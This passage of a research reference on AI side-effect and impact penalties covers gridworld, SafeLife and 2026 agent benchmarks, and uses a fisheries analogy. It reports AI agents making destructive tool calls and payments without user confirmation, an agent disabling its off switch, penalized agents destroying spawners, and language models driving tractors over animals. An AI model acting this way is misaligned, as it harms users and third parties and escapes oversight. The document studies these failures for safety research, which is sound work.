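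The *future task* approach turns the penalty into a reward. Krakovna and colleagues proposed it in 2020 on the ground that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. The agent earns

β × D × Σ over future tasks i of F(i) × γ^(Nᵢ),

where Nᵢ is the number of steps it would need to complete task i from its current state, F(i) is the probability of that task, and β is the importance of the future. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. If returning to the starting state is the only future task, this becomes a plain reward for reversibility.

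Without a baseline, the formula gives the agent a reason to take the sushi, since a future task might involve it. The remedy is to imagine a second agent that did nothing until now, and to reward a future task only when both agents have completed it. If the real agent needs n steps and the idle one needs n′, the reward becomes γ^max(n, n′). The idle agent alone would earn γ^n′. The difference is max(γ^n′ − γ^n, 0), the same term that relative reachability adds up. Krakovna and colleagues proved that, in an environment without chance events, doing nothing maximizes this extra reward, so it alone never gives the agent a reason to interfere.

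### A vase on the short path

The example below uses invented numbers to show how the measures work. An agent starts in the top left square of a six-square room, and its goal is to reach the top right square.

| Start | Vase | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Empty | Empty |

Reaching the goal earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.1. The agent breaks the vase if it steps onto that square. The direct route takes two steps and earns 0.8, while the route through the bottom row takes four and earns 0.6. Without a side-effect penalty, the agent takes the direct route and breaks the vase because that route earns 0.2 more.

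A state consists of the agent's position and the condition of the vase. The vase is intact in five states, because the agent can't stand on the vase's square without breaking it, and broken in the other six. The agent can reach all 11 states at the start, but only six once the vase is broken.

If γ = 1, the baseline is stepwise, and the agent can keep moving after it reaches the goal, relative reachability assigns breaking the vase a deviation of 5/11, or about 0.45. Every step of the longer route has a deviation of 0, because the agent can always walk back. The agent takes the longer route if 0.45λ is more than 0.2, which requires λ above 0.44. AUP gives the same result if it uses one auxiliary goal per state. The future task reward also falls by 5/11 of its maximum when the vase breaks.

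AUP gives a different number with random auxiliary goals. Suppose each goal assigns every state a random reward between 0 and 1, and its value is the highest reward the agent can reach. The best of 11 random rewards averages 11/12, and the best of six averages 6/7, so breaking the vase lowers attainable value by 0.06 on average, or 6.5 percent. To protect the vase, λ now has to be about 3. A λ that suits one measure would be far too low for the other, even with the same vase.

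The auxiliary goals also have to depend on the vase. If the only goal is to stand in the bottom right corner, the agent can do that just as well after breaking the vase, so it receives no penalty.

When γ is below 1, AUP also penalizes ordinary movement slightly, because walking towards one square takes the agent away from others. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) proved a limit on this penalty in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, the value of any goal differs between them by at most a fraction 1 − γᵏ of the greatest possible value. With γ = 0.97, the limit is 3 percent for a change the agent can undo in one step and 26 percent for one that takes ten. AUP therefore gives only a small penalty for moving a crate that the agent could easily put back.

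### The gridworld tests

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested these penalties in gridworlds, small simulated rooms like the one above. Krakovna and colleagues first trained agents with every combination of the three baselines and three measures (unreachability, relative reachability and AUP). In the sushi restaurant, relative reachability and AUP caused interference when the baseline was the starting state. On the belt with the vase, the inaction baseline usually caused offsetting when γ was below 1.

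In another test, the agent had to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, or to the side, where the agent could still move it. Both pushes make the exact starting position unreachable, so the unreachability measure failed with every baseline, and the agent took the quicker route that left the box stuck in the corner. Relative reachability and AUP did almost perfectly on this test, and with the stepwise baseline they passed all three tests.

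Krakovna and colleagues tried eight scales for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't observe. The results therefore show how well each design works when its scale is well chosen. A designer who could score agents this way in a real house would need a penalty less.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli ran five tests. An agent earned 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 points in a hidden score if it caused the side effect. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) used 30 random auxiliary goals, none of which described the side effect. The table shows which versions achieved the best outcome.

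| Penalty | Doesn't wedge crate in corner | Doesn't bump into person | Leaves off switch alone | Doesn't put rescued vase back on belt | Lets pallet reach person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
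| AUP, decreases only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

The comparison is a little unfair to relative reachability because Turner and colleagues tested it with the inaction baseline. They expect it would also pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and a penalty on increases. These two design choices seem to explain the difference in results better than the choice between states and goals does.

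The successful version of AUP also had a perfect model of its environment and could look nine steps ahead. A version without a model disabled the off switch because it compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step. It could still disable the switch after waiting, so the two options looked almost the same.

Five random goals were enough to protect the crate. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to pursue one goal tends to go along with the ability to pursue others. If so, random goals would protect something people care about even though nobody told the agent what it was. The tests also showed that the agent never finished the job when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, and with it the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal, so the penalty was the full λ and the agent earned 1 − λ.

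The 2020 tests of the future task approach included a puzzle in which boxes stand between the agent and some coins. The agent can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes against walls, where they get stuck. Rewarding reversibility did not help, because collecting a coin is irreversible. The agent trapped every box in both the two-box and three-box puzzles, just as it did with no extra reward. When Krakovna and colleagues computed the future task reward exactly, the agent trapped no boxes in the two-box puzzle, but the exact method ran out of memory with three boxes. When a neural network estimated the reward instead, the agent caused an average of 0.53 side effects in the two-box puzzle and 1.04 in the three-box puzzle.

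### SafeLife

A gridworld has a few dozen states and usually one thing the agent can break. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives only if two or three are. Small disturbances can therefore spread far. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones, but nothing for the green patterns that often lie in between.

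Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects by running each level with and without the agent, then calculating how far the green cells would have to move to turn one result into the other. Missing or extra cells also raise the score. A score of 0 means the agent left the green patterns as they would have been without it. Because all green cells count equally, the score can measure depletion but not selective loss.

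Researchers trained agents on task reward alone and tested them on 100 fixed levels of each type. Early in training, side effects fell by 30 to 50 percent as the agents stopped acting at random. After that, the agents got better at the task without getting any safer.

Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. On levels where nothing else moved, a moderate penalty reduced side effects somewhat and a large one led the agents to do nothing. Other levels contained spawners, objects that keep producing new cells at random. An agent under the penalty would destroy the spawners to stop them from changing the board, the same interference as in the sushi restaurant.

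Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tried AUP on SafeLife, which has billions of states, too many to assign a random reward to each. Instead, they trained a neural network to compress what the agent saw into a single number, and maximizing that number became the only auxiliary goal. A second network learned how well the agent could achieve this goal from any state. The agent then trained on the task with the penalty, while λ rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

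| Task | Side effects under AUP | Task reward under AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 28% of those without a penalty | higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns among spawners | 39% | 11% higher |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, though by widely varying amounts. Agents under the simple penalty on changed cells caused fewer side effects than AUP agents in two of the three tasks without spawners, but they earned less reward. In the task with spawners, they usually earned nothing because they wandered erratically.

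Two things limit how far the results generalize to new situations. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels used in training, eight at a time, and side effects tended to increase when the agents trained on more levels. The researchers also can't fully explain why the method worked. Four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results than one, the opposite of what they had expected from the gridworlds. They suspect that the penalty also helped the agent learn the task, which would explain the higher rewards but has little to do with protecting green cells. As in the gridworlds, too large a λ stopped the agent from moving at all.

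### Learning what can't be undone

After SafeLife, some researchers turned to theory. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner recast the problem as a game in which a person tells the AI its real goal only after it has been acting for a while. Until then, the AI does best by maximizing its expected performance over the goals the person might plausibly announce. The designer has to specify which goals are plausible instead of defining a side effect.

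Other researchers worked on estimating reversibility from experience. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* explains that judging whether an action is reversible requires a working knowledge of the physics around the agent, which the agent usually lacks. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) trains a measure of the direction in which an environment changes, and uses it to estimate which states the agent can still reach and to detect side effects. The method needs an environment that tends to lose order over time.

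*There Is No Turning Back*, from 2021, uses a simpler task. It trains a network, without human labels, to predict which of two moments from the agent's past came first. An intact vase always comes before a broken one, so the network learns to order these moments with confidence, which is a sign that the change is irreversible. If the agent wanders between two rooms, it will be in the left one first about half the time, so the network can't do better than chance, and the change counts as reversible. But the order also depends on the agent's habits, so if it had only ever walked from left to right, walking would look irreversible too.

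*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes this method for judging only over a short, fixed period and for using the same cut-off in every situation. It replaces the ordering task with a running estimate of whether the agent can get back within K steps, and adds a mechanism that rolls back bad moves during training. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the agent learns to classify states as reversible or not, so it can ask a person for help when it seems stuck.

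All of these methods address whether an agent can return to an earlier state, which is a narrower question than the one relative reachability addresses. A robot that has to crack eggs gets little guidance from knowing that cracking is irreversible. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) proposes a benchmark for how agents cope with less reversible tasks when nobody resets their environment.

### Agents that know what their tools do

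Many current agents are language models that act by calling tools, such as a function that deletes a calendar event. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, address the same concern as relative reachability and learned reversibility in these agents, but use rules instead of a penalty. Each tool's developer declares which of four effects the tool has. A "pure" tool only computes something, a "read" tool looks at data, a "write" tool makes a change that someone can correct later, and a "destructive" tool does something final. Sending an email is destructive because the recipients will have read it.

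Three rules follow from the declarations. The agent must get the user's confirmation before any destructive call, must not repeat a write that would create a duplicate, and must read data before changing it. A program checks the record of calls against these rules, so nobody needs to judge each case. This approach has no λ to set, and the user decides whether a particular deletion is worth it.

Kovalenko and Redchych built a simulated office with 18 such tools and trained small open models on correct examples. Before this training, their main model, Qwen3-4B, made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks and changed something unrelated in 10 percent of the tasks. After training, it completed 99 percent of the tasks and broke none of the rules.

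They then gave it an online shop with 17 tools it had never seen. In 547 tasks there, the untrained model made 7 unconfirmed destructive calls. The trained model made 37, and a version trained on cleaner data made 24, although both completed more tasks overall. When the task was to buy something, both trained models often paid without the user's confirmation, then paid again if the user objected to the wording of the answer. Three other small models also made more unconfirmed calls in the shop after training.

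This is probably because the model had never seen the declarations. It had learned to ask before using particular office tools, and the names of the shop's tools gave it no cue to do the same. When Kovalenko and Redchych added the declared effects to the tool descriptions and varied the tools' names during training, unconfirmed calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19, a difference that could be due to chance. Another version, which they had trained to decline requests that its tools couldn't serve, made 64 unconfirmed calls.

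## Would those penalties protect the most valuable things?

The gridworld and SafeLife tests couldn't show whether a penalty protects the most valuable instances of something. The calculations below apply the published formulas to cases where some instances are worth more than others. They are this reference's own analysis, not experimental results.

### What carries over from fisheries

An agent under an impact penalty resembles a crew under a catch quota. Both have an objective that leaves out part of what people value, and both have a choice, the crew over which fish to keep and the agent over which side effects to cause. The quota limits tonnes landed, whereas the penalty reduces the agent's total as deviation increases, but the effect on that choice is similar. Of two plans that cause the same deviation, the agent prefers the one that earns more reward, because both incur the same penalty.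 It therefore gets as much reward as possible for whatever deviation it causes, much as a high-grading crew fills its quota with the fish that sell for most. Lindner and colleagues explain mathematically that the penalty weight λ can stand for an implied limit on deviation, and that the agent then behaves as it would under that limit.

The covariance formula carries over too, because it needs only a value and a chance of removal for each instance.

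Most AI side effects can't be inherited, as the effects of fishing can. If an agent deletes the largest files on a disk, the remaining files don't produce smaller ones, so the loss can't build up over generations. The exceptions are agents whose work affects living things, such as one that manages a forest.

Fishing crews also compete. A crew that spares a large fish may only be leaving it for a rival, while an agent that tidies one person's disk usually has no rival. When several agents share a resource, an inaction baseline can fail. Suppose ten agents fish the same bay, and any of them will catch a certain large female if the others don't. She dies in every agent's baseline, so the agent that catches her causes no deviation and is not penalized for her death, even though she would have lived if none of the ten had fished.

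A crew's pay is also a fairly good guide to what the crew will do. An AI system's stated objective may be less reliable, because the system may have learned different values in training. An agent built on a language model has learned from a great deal of human writing, so it might leave a thesis alone even if nobody mentioned the thesis or added a penalty. It might also have learned to care about things nobody intended. The fisheries evidence is therefore a better guide to systems that closely optimize a stated objective than to those that do so only in part.

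### How the measures score the 100 fish

The stock in the earlier example has 60 fish with an egg value of 1 each, 30 with a value of 3 and 10 with a value of 10. The fishery takes 6, 9 and 8 of them, which removes 23 percent of the fish and 45 percent of the egg value. A second fishery that took 14, 7 and 2, nearly the same share of each group, would also remove 23 fish but only 22 percent of the egg value. A penalty on the number of fish would be the same for both fisheries, while a penalty on egg value would be about twice as large for the first. The unreachability measure would be at its maximum of 1 for both, as it would be if a single fish died.

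The result for relative reachability depends on how finely the designer describes the states. Suppose no fish are born, the agent can catch any fish it likes, and γ is 1, so only permanent losses count. If a state records only the number of living fish, there are 101 states, and a fishery that leaves 77 fish can no longer reach 23 of those states.

| What a state records | Number of states | Deviation, selective fishery | Deviation, even fishery |
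|---|---|---|---|
| Number of living fish | 101 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Total egg value | 251 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Number of fish in each value class | 20,801 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Which individual fish are alive | about 10³⁰ | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the description by egg value gives penalties that match the loss in eggs, and a designer who could write that description would already know what to protect. The description by class also gives the selective fishery a larger penalty, but only because the stock has so few large fish. Killing eight of the ten rules out most of the possible numbers of large fish, and the penalty would be the same if those fish were worthless.

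The finest description causes a different problem, because each death halves the number of states the agent can still reach, whichever fish dies. The first death adds 0.5 to the deviation, the second adds 0.25, and the tenth adds about 0.001. Killing all 90 remaining fish adds only about another 0.001 in total. Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to penalize an agent more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. It does, but if the vases can break independently, the penalty for breaking a hundred is almost the same as for breaking ten.

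Fixing the level of detail in advance might not work. Lindner and colleagues warn that an advanced system might benefit from changing its own description of the world to predict better, and its designers would then lose control of the detail. The protection each fish received would also change, without anyone having decided it should.

Under attainable utility preservation (AUP), the penalty depends on whether any auxiliary goal requires what the stock has lost. The table shows how much each fishery reduces the agent's ability to pursue four possible goals.

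| Auxiliary goal | Selective fishery | Even fishery |
|---|---|---|
| Keep at least one fish alive | 0% | 0% |
| Have as many fish as possible | 23% | 23% |
| Have as many eggs as possible | 45% | 22% |
| Have at least five of the largest fish | 100% | 0% |

Random goals would provide little protection here. Suppose the designer gives each of the 20,801 states in the description by class a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. The selective fishery leaves 3,630 of those states within reach. The best of 20,801 random rewards and the best of 3,630 are both almost certainly very close to 1, and they differ on average by only about 0.02 percent. Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough in the gridworlds, but those had only a few dozen states. A finer description therefore pushes the relative reachability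 penalty towards its maximum and the AUP penalty with random goals towards zero. The AUP penalty would be larger for an agent that cared less about the distant future, because it would depend more on nearby states.

Turner and colleagues suggest using goals that are somewhat relevant to the task. A designer could train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keep what it had learned about each goal when giving it a more ambitious job. The agent would then be penalized for anything that affected vases, cleanliness or the widget-making equipment. This would probably work better than random goals, but the goals would still have to distinguish good instances from ordinary ones. If any vase satisfies the vase-handling goal, the penalty for breaking an antique is no larger than the penalty for breaking a cheap replacement.

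### When the number recovers but the kind doesn't

A stock can return to its old numbers with smaller fish that each lay fewer eggs. A penalty that compares only the present number of fish with the starting number would then fall back to zero. Relative reachability would penalize the change only if its state description distinguished fish by size or egg output.

Krakovna and colleagues identify a similar flaw in penalties for losing *empowerment*, a measure of an agent's overall control over its surroundings. An agent could replace the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase and have as much control as before. Relative reachability avoids this mistake because it compares states one by one, so a newly reachable state with a vase doesn't cancel the loss of a state with sushi.

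Slow recovery is harder to handle. Suppose a stock could regain its old numbers in three years and its old body size in 60. With γ = 1, relative reachability treats both as fully recoverable, and neither adds to the penalty. With γ = 0.99 per year, the old numbers have a reachability of 0.97 and the old body size 0.55, so the loss of body size adds more to the penalty. But an agent may act every minute, and with γ = 0.996 per step, the value in some of the AUP tests, a state 1,000 steps away has a reachability of only 0.02. The penalty would then treat both recoveries as if they could never happen. To distinguish them, a designer has to choose γ to suit the speed of the recovery.

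A computer agent can cause the same kind of loss without any evolution. Suppose it frees space by replacing 50,000 photographs with heavily compressed copies. The number of files and their names stay the same. An auxiliary goal of showing the pictures on a phone is no harder to achieve, but a goal of printing them as posters becomes harder.

### When the damage comes all at once

Some losses appear only past a threshold. In the hypothetical herring school with 100 experienced fish and 300 newcomers, the route survives as long as at least 20 percent of the fish know it. An agent could catch 25 experienced herring without losing the route, but catching a 26th would end the migration. A penalty based on the number of fish would increase by the same amount for the 26th as for the first.

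Relative reachability does better if the agent has an accurate model and the states record where the school spawns. It then adds the loss of the route to the penalty for the 26th fish, and with a large enough λ the agent stops at 25. This protects the route but leaves no margin. If a seal then ate one of the remaining experienced herring, the migration would end, and an agent whose model left out seals would have received no penalty for creating that risk. Similarly, an agent could delete all but one copy of a file with little penalty, even if the last copy was on a failing disk.

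Uncertainty about the threshold can help. Suppose the school needs a minimum number of experienced fish to migrate, and the agent assigns equal probability to every number from 51 to 100. Each of the first 50 catches then has a 2 percent chance of ending the migration. If the penalty uses expected losses, it applies to each of those catches instead of only the one that crosses the threshold. The designer still has to ensure that the agent assigns some probability to a threshold existing.

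### When the agent takes fewer but better instances

An agent can also keep its penalty low by high-grading. Suppose it earns 1 point per kilogram, the fish worth 1, 3 and 10 weigh 1, 2 and 5 kilograms, and the penalty subtracts λ for every fish it takes. It then catches only fish that weigh more than λ kilograms.

| λ | Fish the agent takes | Catch | Fish lost | Egg value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
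| 0.5 | All | 170 kg | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | Middle-sized and large | 110 kg | 40% | 76% |
| 3 | Large only | 50 kg | 10% | 40% |
| 6 | None | 0 kg | 0% | 0% |

A larger λ reduces the total damage, but no λ makes the agent catch fish and spare the ten most valuable. Lowering λ until the agent does useful work makes this worse, because the agent first becomes useful just below λ = 5, when it catches exactly those ten.

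Changing what the penalty measures solves the problem in this example. If the agent loses 0.8 points per unit of egg value it destroys, it takes only the 60 small fish. It lands 60 kilograms instead of 50 and destroys 24 percent of the egg value instead of 40 percent.

Lindner and colleagues give a similar example, in which an AI system runs a chemical plant and its penalty depends on the mass of waste the plant releases. If one reaction releases a lot of harmless oxygen and another releases a small amount of something toxic, the penalty is lower for the toxic one. Adjusting λ doesn't help, because a high λ shuts the plant down and a lower one leaves the risk of toxic waste. The penalty would also discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even at no cost, because that would be a change too.

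They conclude that current measures still need somebody to specify the value of different effects. AUP allows this through its auxiliary goals, but it is hard to write goals that capture what people care about in every state, and designers can get them wrong just as they can with the original reward.

They also object to tuning λ by trial and error. The range of useful values may be very narrow, so a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the strength of an AUP-style penalty during use, raising it after observed harm and lowering it otherwise. In the fishing example, adjusting λ can limit how much the agent takes, but the agent always takes the large fish first because they bring the most reward for the same penalty.

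### Resources that serve many goals

AUP has the advantage that its penalty tends to be largest where an optimizer has the most to gain from taking things. Money, energy and computing power help with almost any goal, so an optimizer has a strong reason to take them from people. Taking them also changes how well the agent could pursue many auxiliary goals at once, which AUP penalizes even if nobody has told the agent what people value.

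*Summary for the Alignment Newsletter*, on the forum LessWrong, conjectures that agents with badly chosen goals tend to cause catastrophes because those goals give them the same incentive to seek power. It calls the argument intuitive but "certainly not ironclad".

Suppose an agent is penalized by the average change in its ability to achieve 30 auxiliary goals. If seizing a company's servers would make it 10 percent better at 27 of them, the penalty is 9 percent. Deleting somebody's wedding photographs might make one goal impossible and leave the other 29 unchanged, for a penalty of about 3 percent. If none of the goals involves the photographs, the penalty is zero.

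AUP is thus most promising for protecting things that people value because they are widely useful, such as farmland, savings and servers. It gives much weaker protection to things with more specific value, such as letters, an antique vase or a herring's knowledge of a route. An encrypted diary is an extreme case. The agent can't read it, so destroying it doesn't reduce what the agent could do with its contents, although the owner loses everything in it. Relative reachability would at least penalize the loss of the file.

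A supporter of AUP could reply that an optimizer has little reason to destroy things useful for so few purposes. That is often true of an agent that gathers resources in general, but a narrow objective can give an agent a reason to destroy them. For example, an agent that has to free disk space benefits from deleting a large video even if the video is useful for nothing else.

In a fishery, AUP might limit the total catch without making it less selective. An agent that sold its fish would gain money, which is useful for many goals, so AUP would penalize it roughly in proportion to its income. If all sizes sold for the same price per kilogram, the penalty would work like a flat tax on landings and give the agent no extra reason to spare a large spawner.

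### Reading preferences from the state of the world

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people often want to keep some states within reach much more than others. They suggest multiplying each state's term in relative reachability by a weight. That could protect the best instances, but it requires some way of setting the weights.

An AI system may be able to infer what people value from the way they have already arranged the world. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine a robot that enters a room where a woman called Alice has been walking about for some time without breaking the fragile vase in the middle. If Alice hadn't cared about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot can infer that she wants it to stay whole. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a spotless carpet,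 which suggests that people have deliberately avoided walking on it.

Shah and colleagues' algorithm represents Alice's preferences by a set of weights, θ, on features such as the number of broken vases. It assumes that she usually chooses the better action when the difference is large and acts almost at random when it is small. It then considers every sequence of actions that could have led to the room's present state, s₀, and adds up their probabilities:

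p(s₀ | θ) = Σ over possible pasts that end in s₀ of p(past | θ).

The algorithm chooses the θ that makes the present state most likely. Suppose Alice has crossed the room 20 times. If she didn't care about the vase, she would have a 30 percent chance of breaking it on each trip, compared with 1 percent if she did. The vase's chance of surviving all 20 trips would be 0.08 percent in the first case and 82 percent in the second, so finding it intact is strong evidence that she cares. But if the vase stands where she never walks, it would survive either way, so the robot can't tell from the intact vase whether she cares about it.

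In small simulated rooms, the researchers compared this method with relative reachability and with a penalty on any change in the features. The table shows whether each method led the robot to do what people would want.

| Test | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare a vase near Alice's usual route | yes | yes | yes |
| Spare a toy train that moves by itself | no | yes | yes |
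| Harvest apples without being told to | no | no | yes |
| Replace the train's battery without being told to | no | no | yes |
| Spare a vase far from Alice's usual route | yes | yes | no |

The penalty on changed features led the robot to break the train at once, because a broken train stays in the same place. The method that infers preferences has an advantage in the apple and battery tests because it can recognise changes that people want. Shah and colleagues question whether this ability is always good, since a robot might carry out a task it had inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

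The last test shows the method's main weakness. Alice had no reason to pass the distant vase from her known starting point, so the robot gave the vase almost no weight and broke it. Uncertainty about where Alice started can improve the inference. When the researchers let the algorithm consider every possible starting point, some of the possible routes passed the vase, and the robot spared it.

Krakovna and colleagues expect this method to cause interference in changing environments because it relies on the starting state. It caused none in the train test, but one test can't rule out the problem elsewhere. The method also relies on hand-written features and assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of them. If the only relevant feature is the number of broken vases, the robot can learn that Alice cares about vases but not that she treasures one of them. Protecting the most valuable one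 requires a feature that distinguishes it from the others.

Shah and colleagues also assumed that the robot knew how its environment worked and could list every state. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-written features and the exhaustive search with learned models. Its algorithm could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot of the robot performing it. This makes the approach more practical, but copying a skill doesn't require the algorithm to rank fragile things by value.

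This approach is poorly suited to wild fish stocks. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but it is there in spite of human action, so their algorithm wouldn't infer the preference. It also wouldn't infer that people value large spawning fish, since nobody put them in the sea. If crews have removed most of the large fish, the algorithm could even wrongly infer that people didn't want them in the water. On a well-kept disk, by contrast, backups and careful folder names could reveal quite a lot about which files matter.

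### Asking people

Lindner and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, in which a high penalty could prompt the agent to request feedback instead of avoiding the action. A designer could then find out whether the change was harmful, harmless or welcome. They also cite work by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, whose agent asks an overseer which features of its environment it may change and chooses the most informative questions.

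If the penalty determines when the agent asks, however, the agent may not ask about the right things. Under a penalty on the number of deleted files, it is no more likely to ask about a thesis than about a duplicate download. The agent could ask about every file, but a person who had to answer 1,000 questions might soon start approving deletions without reading the questions. It would probably do better to ask about the files whose value it is least sure of, but then it needs some estimate of value.

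Krakovna and colleagues doubt that human oversight alone would be enough for an agent to learn a general rule for avoiding side effects. They think this would depend on how varied the training situations were and how well the agent generalized from them. They expect a built-in penalty to be more reliable and suggest combining it with oversight, which would reduce the feedback people had to give.

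People's feedback is also limited to what they know. The owner of a disk can usually recognise a thesis, but a fisheries manager might not have known that large females lay more eggs per kilogram. The harm from catching those females might not appear for years. The agent would then need biological research as well as people's opinions.

### Acting under uncertainty about what matters

An agent could also allow for the possibility that its objective is incomplete. Krakovna and colleagues discuss *inverse reward design*, in which an agent considers other reward functions that would have fitted its training environment equally well. Suppose an agent was rewarded for the weight of its catch and trained in waters with only small fish. When it first met a large spawner, it could recognise that the reward had never been tested on such a fish and leave it alone. But the method assumes that the reward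 was right for the training environment. If large fish had been present during training and the designer had forgotten to account for their eggs, the agent would treat that omission as correct.

They also mention *quantilization*, in which an agent picks one of the best few actions instead of always choosing the best. This can make a fishery less selective even if the agent has no information about eggs. In the example of the 100 fish, an agent that picked at random from the heaviest 40 would need about 18 fish to land 50 kilograms and would destroy about 35 percent of the stock's egg value, compared with 40 percent if it took only the ten largest. The improvement is modest because the heaviest 40 still include all the best spawners.

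Another option is to average over several views of what matters. Suppose an agent isn't sure whether the stock's value lies in the number of fish or in their eggs, and its penalty for each catch is the share of value it expects the catch to destroy. If it considers both views equally likely, the penalty for a large fish is about 3.6 times that for a small one. But the large fish weighs five times as much, so the agent still gets more weight per unit of penalty by taking it. It stops preferring large fish only when it gives the egg hypothesis a probability of at least two-thirds.

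Uncertainty therefore protects the best instances only if the agent assigns enough probability to the right hypothesis, which it can't do if that hypothesis isn't among those it considers. An agent that had learned only from fisheries models in which egg output is proportional to weight would have no reason to set a higher penalty per kilogram for catching a large female than a small one.

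## What do current AI agents damage?

The AI agents that people now use at work are mostly language models, and what they avoid damaging depends on their training and instructions, not on an explicit impact penalty. Several research groups tested such agents in 2026 and found plenty of damage to things the agents' objectives omitted, but almost none recorded how much each damaged thing was worth.

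### Tractors, rocks and animals

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had nine language models each run a crew of two tractors harvesting corn on a simulated farm. An autopilot steered. When something blocked the route, the autopilot stopped and the model chose whether to drive on, swerve, or leave the pasture altogether, which used much more fuel. Driving over a rock used 10 units of fuel and dented the tractor, but driving over an animal or a hay bale carried no penalty. Swerving usually used 2 units, though about 22 percent of swerves used none. The tractors had more than enough fuel to bring in the whole harvest without hitting anything.

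One version of the briefing told the models that their team's score depended on crops and teamwork. Another added morality to the score without defining it. The table shows the share of encounters in which each model drove over the animal.

| Model | No mention of morality | Morality in the briefing | Morality, without four driving rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 0.4% | about 1% |
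| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.6% | 0.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.4% | 4.5% | about 1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.0% | 5.4% | 3–5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not comparable | 17.8% | about 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 38.7% | about 4% |
| Mistral Small | 92.2% | 88.8% | no result |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98–99% |

No model hit more than about 1 percent of the rocks, so they all understood the controls and the consequences of a collision. When the briefing didn't mention morality, they treated animals much as Amodei and colleagues expected their box-moving robot to treat a vase. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, reasoned that a pig was "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". This is strong evidence of neglect, but not evidence that the objective required the deaths, because the crews gained very little from killing animals. Under the morality briefing,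 GPT-5.6 Terra harvested more of its crew's own corn than any other model, yet drove over only three animals in 30 shifts. Some models drove over animals even when swerving would have lost them nothing.

The pasture held nine farm animals and nine wild ones, and all nine models drove over the wild ones more often, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. If the models had no preference, all nine would differ in the same direction only about four times in a thousand. Every model also killed boars at a higher rate than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models spared farm animals partly because the animals are worth money to the farmer. But the models never gave that reason in their messages, and they may have treated opossums and mice as pests.

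If value means value to the farmer, this pattern is the opposite of selective loss, though someone who cared more about wild geese than farm geese would call it selective. Either way, the game lacked the usual cause of selective loss in fisheries, which is that a large fish earns a crew more than a small one. A tractor saves no more fuel by driving over a boar than by driving over a pig.

The amount of fuel saved did affect how often agents drove over animals. As the fuel needed to swerve rose from 1 unit to 8, the share of animals Claude Sonnet 5 drove over rose from 17 percent to 38.7 percent. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose by only about 4 percentage points.

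The morality briefing worked well for six of the models, but its effect was fragile. The briefing also contained four driving rules, left over from an earlier version of the game, that never mentioned animals. Removing them cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 38.7 percent to about 4 percent. No single rule explains the change, because restoring any one of them raised the rate by only 2 to 5 points. The briefing's length doesn't explain it either, since filler text about the weather and the radio channel had no clear effect. Reasoning also mattered. With its reasoning mode off, Claude Haiku 4.5 drove over 94.3 percent of animals despite the morality briefing.

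Naming the animals in the objective was more effective. When the briefing listed the treatment of animals as part of the score, Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 19.0 to 0.6 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 7.5 to 0.4 percent. Designers can only do this for features they have thought of.

### Damage from a misjudged task

A fishing crew gains by landing a large spawner. An AI agent can also do damage because it misunderstands what the user wants or what it is allowed to touch. Better understanding would prevent such damage without any change to the objective, so it is weak evidence about whether optimizers destroy valuable things to score higher.

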